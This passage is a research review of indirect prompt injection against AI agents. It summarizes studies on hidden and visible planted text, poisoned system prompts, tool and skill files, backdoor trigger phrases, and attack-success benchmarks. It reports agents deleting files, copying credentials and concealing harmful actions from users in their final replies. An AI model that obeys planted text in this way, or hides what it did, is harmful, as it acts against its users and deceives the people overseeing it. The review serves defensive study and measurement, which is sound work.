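The format matters much more for text that people can't see. *EIA*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, tested an agent that worked in two stages. The model first used a screenshot to decide what to do next, such as entering the user's email address, and then used the page's code to find the right field. The planted text was invisible on the screen, so it could affect only the second stage.

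With GPT-4V, a 2023 model, up to 70% of attempts to capture a particular personal detail succeeded. Attempts to capture the user's whole request always failed, because the model chose what to type before it received the attacker's text. When the researchers made the text faintly visible, the model also received it in the first stage, while choosing what to type, and up to 16% of attempts to capture the whole request succeeded. Even then, these attempts never succeeded with two open models from 2024, perhaps because those models were worse at reading words in an image.

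On these pages, text just above the field that the agent was looking for succeeded in 39% of cases, and text at the very bottom succeeded in 6%. These figures are averages over the three models, all from before 2025. The researchers think the higher position worked better partly because the agent came across the false field before the real one. They assumed that the attacker controlled the website or some of the software behind it, which is far more access than the writer of a review or comment has.

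*VPI-Bench* (short for "visual prompt injection") covers the opposite case, in which the planted text is in plain view. Its 306 cases use imitations of five services and present the attacker's instruction as a pop-up, a chat message or an email that might naturally appear there. The agents ran either in Anthropic's computer-use system, which works from screenshots and can control the whole computer, or in an open-source system that controls only a browser and can also read a page's code. Three language models judged by majority vote whether each attack had succeeded, and they agreed with human judges in 95% of a sample.

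The table gives success rates in per cent for two models from 2025.

| Service | Form of the attack | Claude Sonnet 3.7, whole computer | Claude Sonnet 3.7, browser only | GPT-5, browser only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Pop-up | 31.7 | 100.0 | 96.5 |
| Booking.com | Pop-up | 36.7 | 98.3 | 84.2 |
| BBC News | Pop-up | 16.7 | 96.5 | 96.5 |
| Messenger | Chat message | 46.2 | 16.7 | 76.7 |
| Email | Email | 37.2 | 36.7 | 50.0 |

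The highest rate for an agent that controlled the whole computer was 51%, for the 2024 model Claude Sonnet 3.5 on Messenger.

Claude Sonnet 3.7 fell for nearly every pop-up in one system and about a third or fewer in the other, but the second system was more vulnerable to chat messages. These results don't establish that screenshots protect an agent from pop-ups, because Anthropic's system had an extra layer of defence and the two systems faced different malicious tasks. The Messenger figures also rest on only 23 cases, divided between the two systems. The table does show that the ranking of surfaces by risk depends on a product's tools and safeguards as well as its model.

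Cao and colleagues give two reasons for the low rate on the news site with the whole-computer agents, both about how well the attack fits its surroundings. Pop-ups are unusual on that site, and the user wanted only a summary of the day's news, which gave the agent no reason to touch files on the computer.

Screenshots also lack the labels that structured data provides, so only the layout separates the site's own words from a stranger's. Mou and colleagues found that attacks succeeded more often when a tool returned free text than when it returned the same kind of material in JSON or YAML, which name each field. Labels offer limited protection, however, since Choi and colleagues were able to forge them. *AgentHijack* (2026) reports that even an image patch with no readable text can lead an agent that reads images to run harmful commands.

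Cao and colleagues used a kind of message that a person watching the screen would usually notice. They assumed that nobody was watching, because people use such agents so they can do something else.

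## Misleading system prompts and why they add to the danger

An agent reads its system prompt before it opens any email or web page, and it judges much of what it reads later by the rules there. In Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's main experiment, the system prompt let the email assistant send mail if the user had authorised it. The attacker's forged messages worked because they appeared to meet that condition.

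A misleading system prompt gives the agent false information about whom to trust or what it may do, either by mistake or because someone tampered with it. There are good reasons to expect planted text to do more damage to an agent with such a prompt, but the evidence is mostly indirect.

### How a prompt comes to mislead

A system prompt can look innocent and still permit too much. In *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, Litvak (2026) had 11 models decide whether an email agent should open the links in 2,000 synthetic emails, half of them phishing. When the prompt described the agent as an executive assistant whose main concern was avoiding delays, the models let through 55% of the phishing emails on average. A security-first prompt reduced that to 7%, but the models then blocked 57% of the legitimate emails. GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, let through from under 1% to 97% of the phishing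 emails, depending on the prompt.

These rates show that a developer can weaken an agent's judgement just by asking for efficiency. They don't measure prompt injection, because the emails were meant to fool people, not to redirect agents.

A system prompt can also lead an agent to trust a source it shouldn't. *The Devil is in the Context* distinguishes planted instructions that arrive through sources the system's policy trusts, such as email from internal senders, from those that arrive through untrusted sources. Trusting internal email is sensible until an attacker gets into a colleague's account or a colleague forwards a stranger's text. Developers usually write such rules to help the agent tell good mail from bad.

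*System Prompt Poisoning* (2025) treats tampering with the prompt as an attack in its own right. Let sᵗ be the original system prompt, sᵖ the altered one, and f_M(s, x) the response of model M to a user's message x. The attack works on a set X of user messages if

f_M(sᵖ, x) ≠ f_M(sᵗ, x) for every x in X.

The larger X is, the more general the attack. An email with planted text affects only the runs that read it, while an altered system prompt is in every conversation until someone notices. Taken literally, the inequality would also cover a new greeting or random variation between two runs with the same prompt, so it must refer only to systematic changes that serve the attacker.

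Tampering with a system prompt requires access that the author of an email doesn't have. In *Agent Security Bench (ASB)*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024) point out that many people outsource the writing of system prompts to freelancers or to tools that promise to improve them. A dishonest freelancer or a malicious tool could insert misleading instructions. An employee or intruder who can edit the application's settings could presumably do the same.

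Agents give tool descriptions and skill files authority similar to the system prompt's, though neither is strictly part of it. A tool description explains what a tool does and how to call it. A skill file contains instructions for a type of job, which the agent loads when such a job comes up. Both are written by whoever publishes the tool or skill, often on a third-party platform, so a malicious publisher can mislead every agent whose operator installs it.

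### The standing of tools and skills

Guo and colleagues, who compared planted instructions in README and data files, also tried the same instructions outside the environment, at the end of the user's request and at the end of a tool's description. The table shows how often (in per cent) an agent running on GPT-5.4 followed the instructions.

| Attacker's goal | User's request | Tool description | README |
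|---|---|---|---|
| List all files | 100 | 100 | 86 |
| Add insecure database code | 100 | 97 | 79 |
| Copy the account file | 100 | 100 | 17 |
| Write a biased selection function | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Add a dangerous command shortcut | 67 | 100 | 0 |
| Delete the account file | 66 | 67 | 0 |

The agent never deleted the account file when the instruction was in the README, but deleted it in two thirds of runs when the same instruction was in a tool description. The agent also followed text in the user's request, which is less surprising because agents are supposed to follow their users.

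Guo and colleagues label the first column "prompt", but this doesn't mean the system prompt, which they didn't test. Since the instruction hierarchy ranks the system prompt above the user, instructions there might well be at least as effective, but that is an extrapolation.

*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap with a much wider range of attacks. The researchers built working imitations of more than 50 services, including Gmail, Slack and PayPal. An automated attacker developed attacks against a stand-in agent, usually one running on GPT-5.1, and the researchers then tried the successful ones on other agents. Against GPT-5.4, attacks through skill files succeeded 83.3% of the time and attacks through the environment 22.2%. The gap was much smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.5 running in Claude Code, where the rates were 27.8% and 19.7%.

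The tasks differed between routes, so this comparison is less controlled than Guo and colleagues' test with identical text. Chen and colleagues suggest that agents treat the environment as external but skills and tools as their own. The software around the model also matters. Across all attacks in which the user was innocent, those on GPT-5.2 succeeded 46.7% of the time in OpenAI's agent software and 35.6% of the time in OpenClaw.

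### Permission that the prompt has already given

A misleading system prompt might add to the danger by granting the permission that planted text says the agent has. Suppose the system prompt told the email assistant that it may acknowledge contracts for anyone in the company. Olivia Sanchez's statement that the assistant was already authorised would then seem correct to the assistant, even if it checked its rules carefully.

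The best evidence on permissive prompts comes from *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (Leong, 2026), in which agents had a tool for deleting files. The permissive system prompt told the agent to consult its stored memory and did not forbid deletion. The attacker had placed a record in that memory, written as an official notice, calling for the files to be deleted.

In a test of ten models in October 2026, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each tried to delete the files in all 150 runs, while two Claude models never did. Leong then replaced the official notice with a casual request from a colleague, who claimed no authority and explained that the directory held old scratch files. With this request, every model, including both Claude models, tried to delete the files in at least 71 of its 150 runs, and six of the ten did so more often than with the official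 notice.

With a permissive prompt, the attacker may not need to forge any authority. Leong doesn't count obeying the casual request as a failure to rank instructions correctly, because nothing in that set-up prohibited deletion. The agents were ready to act on a note whose author they couldn't verify. GPT-4.1-mini tried to delete the files in 84 of 150 runs even after reading a maintenance note that contained no request.

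Small changes to other instructions also had a large effect. Leong asked the models to examine the suspicious record before acting, and varied the wording of the request. With a brief request to report its findings, GPT-4.1-mini went on to delete in 7 of 150 runs. As Leong added a list of things to check, permission to proceed with the task and a neutral question about whether the claims were authentic, deletions rose to 150 of 150 runs, and the number of responses that called the record untrustworthy fell from 143 to none. Permission to proceed was only one of the additions, so the test doesn't show its separate effect.

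In Leong's new runs, models that had been asked to examine the record stated a doubt in only 25 of 509 deletions. The first version of the paper had reported something like models recognizing the forgery and obeying it anyway, but the revised version withdraws this claim because the original measure had counted responses that said there was *no* sign of fabrication.

All of these tests used harmless stand-in files. Leong also accessed the commercial models through a gateway and couldn't confirm which version of each model responded, so small differences between models mean little.

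### No rule to break

The instruction hierarchy suggests a different explanation. The fixed rule described earlier applies only when instructions conflict. Under that rule, an agent whose system prompt forbids deleting files should ignore a planted order to delete some. But if the system prompt doesn't mention deletion, there is no conflict, and the rule, taken literally, leaves the order in place. OpenAI's further default, that text from tools has no authority of its own, should still stop the agent, but the model has to apply that default without the cue of a visible conflict.

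Leong's experiments fit this account. In the permissive set-up, memory held both the attacker's record and a genuine one with an instruction to preserve the files, so two records of the same rank conflicted. A restrictive version of the system prompt granted read-only access and prohibited deletion, so the attacker's record then conflicted with the developer's instructions.

With the restrictive prompt, 15 models tried to delete files in 1.8% of 7,500 runs. With the permissive prompt, 29 models tried to do so in 20.2% of runs on average. The two tests used different models and different wordings of the attack, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the prompt. A smaller test paired each prompt with both the old and new wordings, and no model deleted anything with the restrictive prompt and the new wording.

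However, banning an action does not always stop a model from taking it. One record led two open models to call the deletion tool despite the read-only prompt. Each did so in all 50 repeats, but Leong had removed the randomness from their output, so the repeats count as only one case per model.

These results can't separate the two explanations, since a ban both withdraws the permission and creates a conflict. The same is true of the explicit boundary that stopped two of three models from writing to outsiders in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's test. The results do support the practical value of clear prompts. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of 19 models with 41,824 attacked runs, likewise found that stricter instructions were the most effective single defence tested. Warnings about pop-ups, however, had done little to protect 2024 models.

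### What goal drift adds

Studies of goal drift, in which an agent gradually departs from its objective, also test the hierarchy explanation. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had models manage a simulated investment fund. They used the system prompt to instruct the agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the emissions of the companies it invested in. The agent then received news reports and stakeholder emails that pressed for the opposite goal without ordering the agent to adopt it.

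They measured drift by comparing each run with an undisturbed one. If φ_b is the share of its budget that the agent spends on suitable stocks when nobody presses it, and φ_e is the share under pressure, then the drift score is

GD = φ_b − φ_e,

or zero if the result would be negative. An agent that falls from 80% to 60% scores 0.2.

When the prompt simply stated the goal, the four models, all from 2024, scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when the goal was profit and between 0.25 and 0.37 when it was low emissions. A firmer prompt, which added that this was the agent's only goal and that it should ignore the other goal completely, significantly reduced drift in all four models for both goals.

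Newer models are more resistant. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026), every model except GPT-4o-mini, which dates from 2024, resisted the same kind of pressure almost perfectly for 30 steps. But several drifted when they took over a fund that GPT-4o-mini had already moved away from its goal. Stating explicitly in the prompt that the whole budget, including stocks already held, had to serve the goal helped GPT-5-mini a great deal but made little difference to most other models.

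Menon and colleagues then tested the hierarchy directly by having the user ask for the opposite of the system prompt's goal. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 followed the system prompt in every run and also resisted drift well. Qwen3-235B followed it next most often but drifted readily in other settings. Gemini 2.5 Flash and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly followed the user, yet they drifted less than Qwen3-235B elsewhere.

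The models came out in a noticeably different order in the two kinds of test, so an agent's resistance probably doesn't depend mainly on how well it settles open conflicts between instructions of different rank. This is only an analogy to environmental injection, because the pressure came through the user's messages and there was no misleading system prompt. But it suggests that an agent can correctly identify which instructions take priority and still stray from them under pressure from its surroundings that doesn't openly contradict them.

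In another experiment, they replaced the goal in the system prompt with its opposite after 15 steps. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, but Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently continued with the old goal. An operator who corrects a misleading prompt mid-task may therefore also need to restart the task.

### A source that the prompt vouches for

A misleading prompt could also make a particular source more credible. In the clearest example, from Litvak's study, some prompts told the models to prioritize whether the sender's domain matched the domains in the email's links. With this rule, GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, caught 93.7% of the phishing emails and blocked only 3.8% of the legitimate ones.

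An attacker can satisfy the rule by registering one domain and using it for both. The collection contained 73 phishing emails of this kind, and the same 2024 model with the same prompt caught 30.1% of them. Litvak examined the models' longer explanations for letting such emails through, and 98% were consistent with the model taking the match as a sign of honesty. The models had followed their instructions, which were based on the false assumption that a match indicates an honest email.

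The original prompt must have caused part of the drop in performance, because a different prompt that took account of this trick reversed some of it. Those 73 emails may also have been harder to recognise under any prompt.

The rule also lowered detection rates in some careful models. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 94.6% of all phishing emails on average under six general prompts, but only 75.4% when told to concentrate on domains. GPT-5.2 fell from 94.7% to 85.0%. The prompt had asked them to prioritize this sign, not to ignore the others. But part of the decline may come from the models becoming less indiscriminately suspicious, which would be an improvement, since Claude Haiku 4.5 had also blocked 81.2% of legitimate emails under the general prompts.

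A conscientious developer could easily arrive at such a rule, because it looked nearly perfect in the main collection, where 98.4% of the legitimate emails had matching domains. Litvak then tried 100 legitimate emails that linked to other domains, as a colleague's message with a link to a shared document would. GPT-4o-mini, the 2024 model, blocked 72 of them. A rule of this kind can block legitimate emails while letting an attacker's through.

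### The four-cell test

Each explanation implies that a misleading prompt and planted text have a larger effect together than their separate effects would predict. Testing this requires four conditions, each pairing a sound or misleading prompt with a clean or injected environment. The figures below, invented for illustration, give the share of runs in which the agent takes a harmful action.

| | Clean environment | Injected environment |
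|---|---|---|
| Sound prompt | 0% | 20% |
| Misleading prompt | 10% | 28% if the effects are independent |

If the two causes are independent, the bottom-right figure would be 28%, because the agent avoids the harmful action only when both causes fail, which happens in 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of runs. Adding the two rates would give 30%, but that double-counts the runs in which both causes take effect.

So a rise from 20% to 28% would show only that the agent can fail in two separate ways. An attacker would benefit, but the misleading prompt wouldn't have made the agent more susceptible to the planted text. A figure clearly above 28% would show that the prompt and the planted text strengthen each other's effect. A figure clearly below it would mean that one weakens the other, perhaps because an odd prompt makes the model more cautious.

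Agents sometimes do harm even with a sound prompt and a clean environment. If p₀₀ is the rate in that cell, p₁₀ the rate with only the misleading prompt and p₀₁ the rate with only the planted text, the independent figure becomes

1 − (1 − p₁₀)(1 − p₀₁) / (1 − p₀₀).

With a background rate of 5%, the example would give 24% instead of 28%.

The comparison is fair only if the model, tasks and planted text stay the same throughout, and if the clean version contains a harmless item where the planted one would be. If the true figure in the last cell were 38%, the experiment would also need roughly 330 independent runs per cell to have an 80% chance of detecting the ten-point excess at the usual 5% significance level. Repeating a few scenarios many times doesn't provide enough independent runs, because the repeats tend to give similar results. When Leong accounted for the similarity between runs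 of the same model, the margin of error for one estimate became 4.5 times as wide.

### Attacks that arrive together

Several studies have combined attacks, and some describe the combined effect as greater than the sum of the separate effects. None of these combinations pairs a misleading system prompt with planted text, but they show that separate weaknesses often reinforce each other.

Boisvert, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *DoomArena*, report that attacks "often combine constructively". In one test, web agents on a copy of a discussion site faced a malicious banner, a malicious pop-up or both. Chen and colleagues combined attacks through tools with attacks through the environment. Agent Security Bench has a "mixed attack" that joins instructions in the user's prompt, instructions in tool results and false records in memory. (The benchmark also has a "combined attack", which only mixes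 several wordings in one piece of text.)

The next table compares the measured rates with what independent attacks would produce, all in per cent.

| Study | Model | Each attack alone | Together, if independent | Together, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boisvert and colleagues | GPT-4o (2024) | 80.7, 97.4 | 99.5 | 98.2 |
| Boisvert and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 60.5, 88.5 | 95.5 | 96.4 |
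| Chen and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | 41.7, 22.2 | 54.6 | 53.5 |
| Chen and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.4, 19.7 | 44.9 | 32.1 |
| Chen and colleagues | Gemini 3 Pro | 63.4, 26.7 | 73.2 | 65.0 |
| Zhang and colleagues (Agent Security Bench) | Average of 13 models (2024 or earlier) | 72.7, 27.6, 7.9 | 81.8 | 84.3 |

Most of the measured rates are close to or below those expected if the routes acted independently. Chen and colleagues' figures also come from different tasks for each route, which can produce odd results. With GPT-5.4, attacks that combined skill files and tools succeeded 43.6% of the time, far less often than attacks through skill files alone.

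Some models in Agent Security Bench differ from the average. For Mixtral-8x7B, a model from before 2025, the mixed attack succeeded 55% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if the individual attacks worked independently. But the rates for the single injections are averages over five wordings, some weaker than others, so part of the difference could come from the mixed attack using a better wording.

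The strongest sign of a real interaction comes from another of Boisvert and colleagues' tests, in which an agent served customers of an online shop. A malicious product catalogue alone succeeded against GPT-4o, a 2024 model, in 34.8% of runs, and adding a malicious customer raised this to 70.8%. If the two attacks worked independently, the customer alone would have to succeed in about 55% of runs to produce that combined rate. In a similar test with an airline, a malicious customer succeeded against the same model in only 29.3% of runs.

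However, the combined figure is probably inflated because it counts only the runs in which both attacks had a chance to take effect. The same combination barely affected Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also from 2024, whose figure went from 39.1% to 39.5%. The effect also varied with the task, as the two attacks tended to succeed together when the customer wanted to cancel an order and fail together when the customer wanted to return something.

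An attacker who controls both parts can design them to depend on each other. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a skill file contained a destructive command, a tool description linked it to a keyword, and an email supplied the keyword. The email would have been harmless to any other agent. Agent Security Bench includes a related attack, in which the attacker adds worked examples to the system prompt that show a meaningless phrase leading to a harmful step. The agent behaves normally until the phrase appears in a user's request. Across the 13 models, all from 2024 or earlier, the attack succeeded 42.1% of the time on average, with 100% for GPT-4o and 17.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

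*The Devil is in the Context* warns that defences which inspect each input separately may miss an attack whose parts look innocent. But attacks built from parts designed to fit together can't show whether a carelessly written system prompt makes an agent more susceptible to a stranger's email, because whoever wrote the prompt never planned for the attacker's text.

No published study seems to have run the four-cell test with system prompts and planted text, so the claim that the two amplify each other rests on indirect evidence. Leong comes closest, finding that GPT-4.1-mini's attempted deletions under the permissive prompt rose from 56% with the harmless maintenance note to 100% with the forged notice. Measuring how much of that rise depended on the prompt would require matching runs under the read-only prompt. Litvak did run a four-cell experiment, but it crossed the system prompt with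 the user's prompt. Its results suggest that combined effects are hard to predict, since Gemini 3 Flash caught 98.5% of phishing emails when only the system prompt urged caution and 85.7% when both prompts did.

A full experiment could also use several misleading prompts to separate the three explanations. If credibility matters, a prompt that describes one sender as trustworthy should make planted text more effective only when it comes from that sender. If permission matters, a prompt that permits an action should make requests for that action more effective, whoever sends them. If the missing conflict is the cause, removing a ban should be enough, even when the prompt grants no permission and describes no sender as trustworthy.

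## How often current agents are diverted

Attack success rates differed widely across three large tests published in 2026. In a public competition, attacks succeeded in 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts, depending on the model. The range was 10.7% to 29.6% in LivePI, which used a live computer with real accounts, and 3.2% to 41.9% in INFUSE, which gave agents long command-line tasks.

The choice of models explains only part of the difference in success rates between studies. Attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded 1.3% of the time in the competition and 8.4% of the time in INFUSE. Most of the difference comes from what the attackers knew, how hard they tried and what the researchers counted as a success.

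### A competition with prizes

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports the results of a competition that Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran with several AI developers and the British government's AI Security Institute. Over three weeks, 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes. They made 271,588 attack attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 of these (3.2%) succeeded.

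In each scenario, the participant wrote text for one fixed place, such as the body of an email or a comment in a code file. The participant could read the whole conversation up to that point and knew exactly which harmful action the agent had to take for the attack to succeed. The planted text was always in the last material the agent received, so the agent could hardly miss it. The harmful action was related to the agent's job. For example, the participant might have to get an assistant that was checking for urgent mail to mark a message about a contract deadline as read, so that the user would miss the deadline.

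Real attackers seldom know this much, so Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on an agent's vulnerability within a single turn. This reasoning accounts for what attackers know, but less clearly for how skilled they are. The researchers found five families of nearly identical attacks that worked in several scenarios, and in four of these families a single participant had written every attack. The largest family, which presented the agent's situation as a simulation, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. If all participants had been as skilled as the ones who wrote these attacks, the success rate would presumably have been higher.

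Attacks diverted agents that called tools through text in 4.8% of attempts, agents that operated a screen in 3.1%, and coding agents in 2.5%. This order varied by model. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest overall rate, 8.5%, largely because attacks on it succeeded 16.2% of the time when it operated a screen. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest, 0.5%, and was also diverted most often when it operated a screen.

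### Hiding the attack from the user

In most scenarios, participants also had to keep the user from noticing the attack. Many users read only an agent's final reply, so an assistant that hides the deadline email and then presents a normal summary does more damage than one that mentions hiding it.

An automatic check tested whether the agent had taken the harmful action. A second check scored the final reply from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, and the reply had to score above 7 on each. One criterion always required the reply to give no sign of the planted text or the harmful action. Others could, for instance, require it to mislead the user about what the agent had done. Of the 41 scenarios, 32 used both checks, seven used only the first and two used only the second.

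The extra requirement lowers the reported rates considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those also passed the check on the reply, giving the final rate of 8.5%. The most robust models took the harmful action in 1% to 3% of attempts. Only 24% of Claude Opus 4.5's harmful actions passed the check on the reply, compared with 42% of Claude Haiku 4.5's. Comparing their final rates therefore exaggerates how much less often Claude Opus 4.5 took the harmful action.

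Dropping the concealment requirement would not simply restore the higher figures, because participants with nothing to hide would have written different attacks. The check also covers only the agent's final reply. Many products also show a log of the agent's tool calls, though Dziemian and colleagues doubt that people can inspect long logs effectively.

The success rate depends just as much on which attacks are counted. Participants could see how the agent responded to an attack before deciding whether to submit it for judging. The published rates divide successes by all attempts, including those never submitted. Of the 67,634 submitted attacks, 12.8% succeeded, four times the overall rate.

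### Prepared attacks on long jobs

*INFUSE*, published in October 2026, tested 56 prepared attack scenarios, such as stealing credentials or inserting a backdoor. The researchers planted each one wherever it could fit in 40 command-line tasks and did not revise any attack after seeing it fail. In each run, the agent carried out the whole task in an isolated container, using one shell command per turn. Of the 41,824 attacked runs, 26,220 had no added defence.

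A language model read the record of each of these undefended runs and judged that the planted text had influenced the agent's actions or decisions in 19.6% of cases, averaged over the models tested. Automatic checks found concrete evidence, such as a stolen file or a changed credential, in 15.4%.

Seven of the 19 models date from before 2025. The language model judge put the average attack success rate at 23.9% for those seven and 17.1% for the other twelve, so the headline figure slightly overstates the danger with newer models. But the judge probably missed some successful attacks. On a sample reviewed by human annotators, it agreed with them only moderately (κ = 0.53, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce) and tended to overlook compromised runs. A committee of three models agreed with the annotators much more closely (κ = 0.92).

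Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate in the benchmark, 3.2%, but a spending limit cut its runs short, and the researchers warn against reading the figure as evidence of robustness. The same model's rate was 11.4% by the automatic checks. At the other end, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's rate was high by both methods, at 41.9% by the judge and 36.2% by the checks.

Models openly refused in at most 1% of runs, and they were not reliably more careful when the task was about security. In a subset of 20 attacks, the attack success rate on one security task was 49.1%, close to the highest for any task.

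The software around the model also affected the outcome. The researchers took 456 cases in which an attack had succeeded and replayed them in two widely used coding products, Claude Code and Codex CLI, with the same model and task. The attack worked again in only 102 cases (22.4%). The products may well be safer than the simple agent in the main test, but some of the drop could be chance, because every selected attack had already succeeded once and an agent's behaviour varies between runs. In the competition, many successful attacks failed when Dziemian and colleagues repeated them on the same model. The replays also left out attacks that had failed in the simple agent but might have worked in the products.

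### Capability and robustness

More capable models were not consistently harder to divert. In the competition, models with higher scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, had slightly lower attack success rates (r = −0.31). With only 13 models, a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.3). INFUSE has a similarly weak correlation of −0.28 with MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.

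Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training affect its resistance to attacks more than its general ability does. In the competition, attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% against Kimi K2, though both models score about 85% on GPQA Diamond. Within Anthropic's family, attacks succeeded less often against the more capable models: 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5, 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% for Haiku 4.5. OpenAI's models showed no such order in INFUSE, where the rates were 8.4% for GPT-5-Nano, 26.3% for GPT-5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.4.

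A model's capability can also help the attacker. GPT-5 often mistook planted instructions for a necessary part of the job and carried them out alongside the rest. It completed the user's task in 94.3% of its attacked runs, so a user who checked only whether the work was done would usually have been satisfied. Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from 2024, acted on planted text in 29.9% of runs according to the judge, but the automatic checks found evidence of success in only 16.2%. It may often have tried to do what the attacker wanted and failed.

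INFUSE also found that models that took more steps to do ordinary jobs tended to have higher attack success rates (r ≈ 0.50). But for any one model, longer runs were no more likely to be compromised than shorter ones, so the number of steps is probably not the cause. Models that work more thoroughly may also be more likely to follow instructions they find along the way, though the study didn't test this.

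### A live deployment

To make the tests in LivePI (May 2026) realistic, Zhao and colleagues installed OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, on a rented server and connected it to test accounts on Gmail, WhatsApp, Slack and Telegram, and to a cryptocurrency wallet holding a small real balance. If an attack made the agent send money or switch off the firewall, the researchers could inspect the transaction or the changed setting.

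Each of the 169 attacks was run once against each of five models. The table gives success rates in per cent. The second column is recalculated from the published results without the 15 attacks that arrived by group chat.

| Model | All attacks | Without group chat | Email | Local document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.7 | 1.9 | 2 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 16.6 | 8.4 | 6 | 12 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 27.2 | 20.1 | 20 | 34 |
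| GLM-5 | 27.8 | 20.8 | 6 | 50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.6 | 22.7 | 12 | 30 |

Every group-chat attack succeeded against every model. These attacks account for 15 of Claude Opus 4.6's 18 failures. The researchers traced the problem to OpenClaw, which labelled tool results correctly but labelled messages from anyone in a group as coming from the user. A stranger in the group could therefore give the agent orders without forging anything, even from an account that had no permission to message the agent privately. Even a model that followed the instruction hierarchy perfectly would obey, because the software labels the stranger's message as the user's.

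The rate for Claude Opus 4.6 therefore mostly reflects a flaw in one program, OpenClaw. The rate still matters to OpenClaw's users, because they use the model and the program together. But changing how OpenClaw labels messages might protect them more than switching to a better model.

All four attacks through links to code repositories succeeded against four of the models, and two succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6. The harmful behaviour was in code that the agent fetched and ran, so these cases resemble ordinary malicious software as much as misleading text. Four cases are far too few to estimate a rate. Even in the larger groups, rates of 2% and 6% represent one success and three.

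### Why the rates disagree

The main differences between the three tests are as follows.

| | Competition | INFUSE | LivePI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's knowledge | The conversation so far and the exact target action | Where text can be planted in each task | The agent's channels and the resources it can reach |
| Attacker's effort | People revising their attacks for prizes | Prepared attacks | Prepared attacks |
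| Harm | An action related to the task | Five categories, from data theft to tampering with software packages | Five fixed goals, such as a money transfer |
| Success | The harmful action, usually concealed | Influence on the agent's actions or decisions | The goal met because of the planted text |
| Rate based on | Every attempt, including drafts | Every run | One run of each case |

The competition's attackers knew the most and could learn from their failures, which should raise its rates, but its strict scoring lowers them. If an agent began to follow the planted text but called the tool with the wrong details, the attack would count as a failure in the competition, whereas the judge in INFUSE could count the agent as compromised.

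Differences in scoring can't explain all of the variation, however. In the competition, GPT-5 was among the models that took the harmful action in only 1% to 3% of attempts, even before any check for concealment. In INFUSE, automatic checks found concrete evidence that the attack had succeeded in 25.8% of its runs. The difference in tasks probably matters, since coding agents have good reason to follow instructions in a project's files. The settings also differed, because the competition's organisers had switched off GPT-5's extended reasoning. Chen and colleagues' figure of 22.2% for environmental attacks on GPT-5.4 comes from yet another combination of tasks, attacks and software.

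The choice of attacks can change the result even when the model and scenarios stay the same. After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues collected 2,679 attacks that had each succeeded at least once and ran them against all the models. The attack success rate rose from 8.5% to 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.5% to 2.5% for Claude Opus 4.5. It was 16% for Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the competition.

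The success of those attacks depended heavily on which model they were developed against. None of the attacks collected against Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. But the 44 attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, depending on the model. A benchmark built by attacking a weak model can therefore make a strong one look almost invulnerable.

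### One success in many attempts

An attacker who can keep sending emails needs only one of them to work. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

At the 0.5% rate of Claude Opus 4.5, this gives 63% for 200 attempts.

Attempts on the same agent are not independent, because some scenarios are much easier to exploit than others. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5, an average of roughly 324 for each of the 37 scenarios in the final results. If they had spread their attempts evenly and each attempt had the same 0.5% chance of success, they would have broken about 30 scenarios, but they broke only 13. The formula therefore overstates the risk in the scenarios that nobody broke and understates it in those they broke repeatedly.

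Anthropic measured how often prompt injection succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6, and VentureBeat reported the results from the February 2026 system card. When the agent operated a graphical interface with extended thinking and no added safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of cases, or 57.1% with safeguards. Repeated attempts helped the attacker far less than they would have if each attempt were independent, since the rate without safeguards would then have passed 78.6% after eight attempts.

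In a constrained coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts. A single figure for the model would have hidden this contrast.

Dziemian and colleagues found that the number of successful attacks on each model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts throughout the competition, with no sign that attackers were running out of ideas. They add that even a low success rate matters for agents that process thousands of outside items a day, although most such items contain no attack.

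### What developers report

Developers test newer models than most outside researchers can, but they choose the tests themselves. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) covers prompt injection in coding, computer use and browser use, and includes tests by outside attackers. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards for subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic calls this model its most robust so far on an external benchmark of indirect prompt injection.

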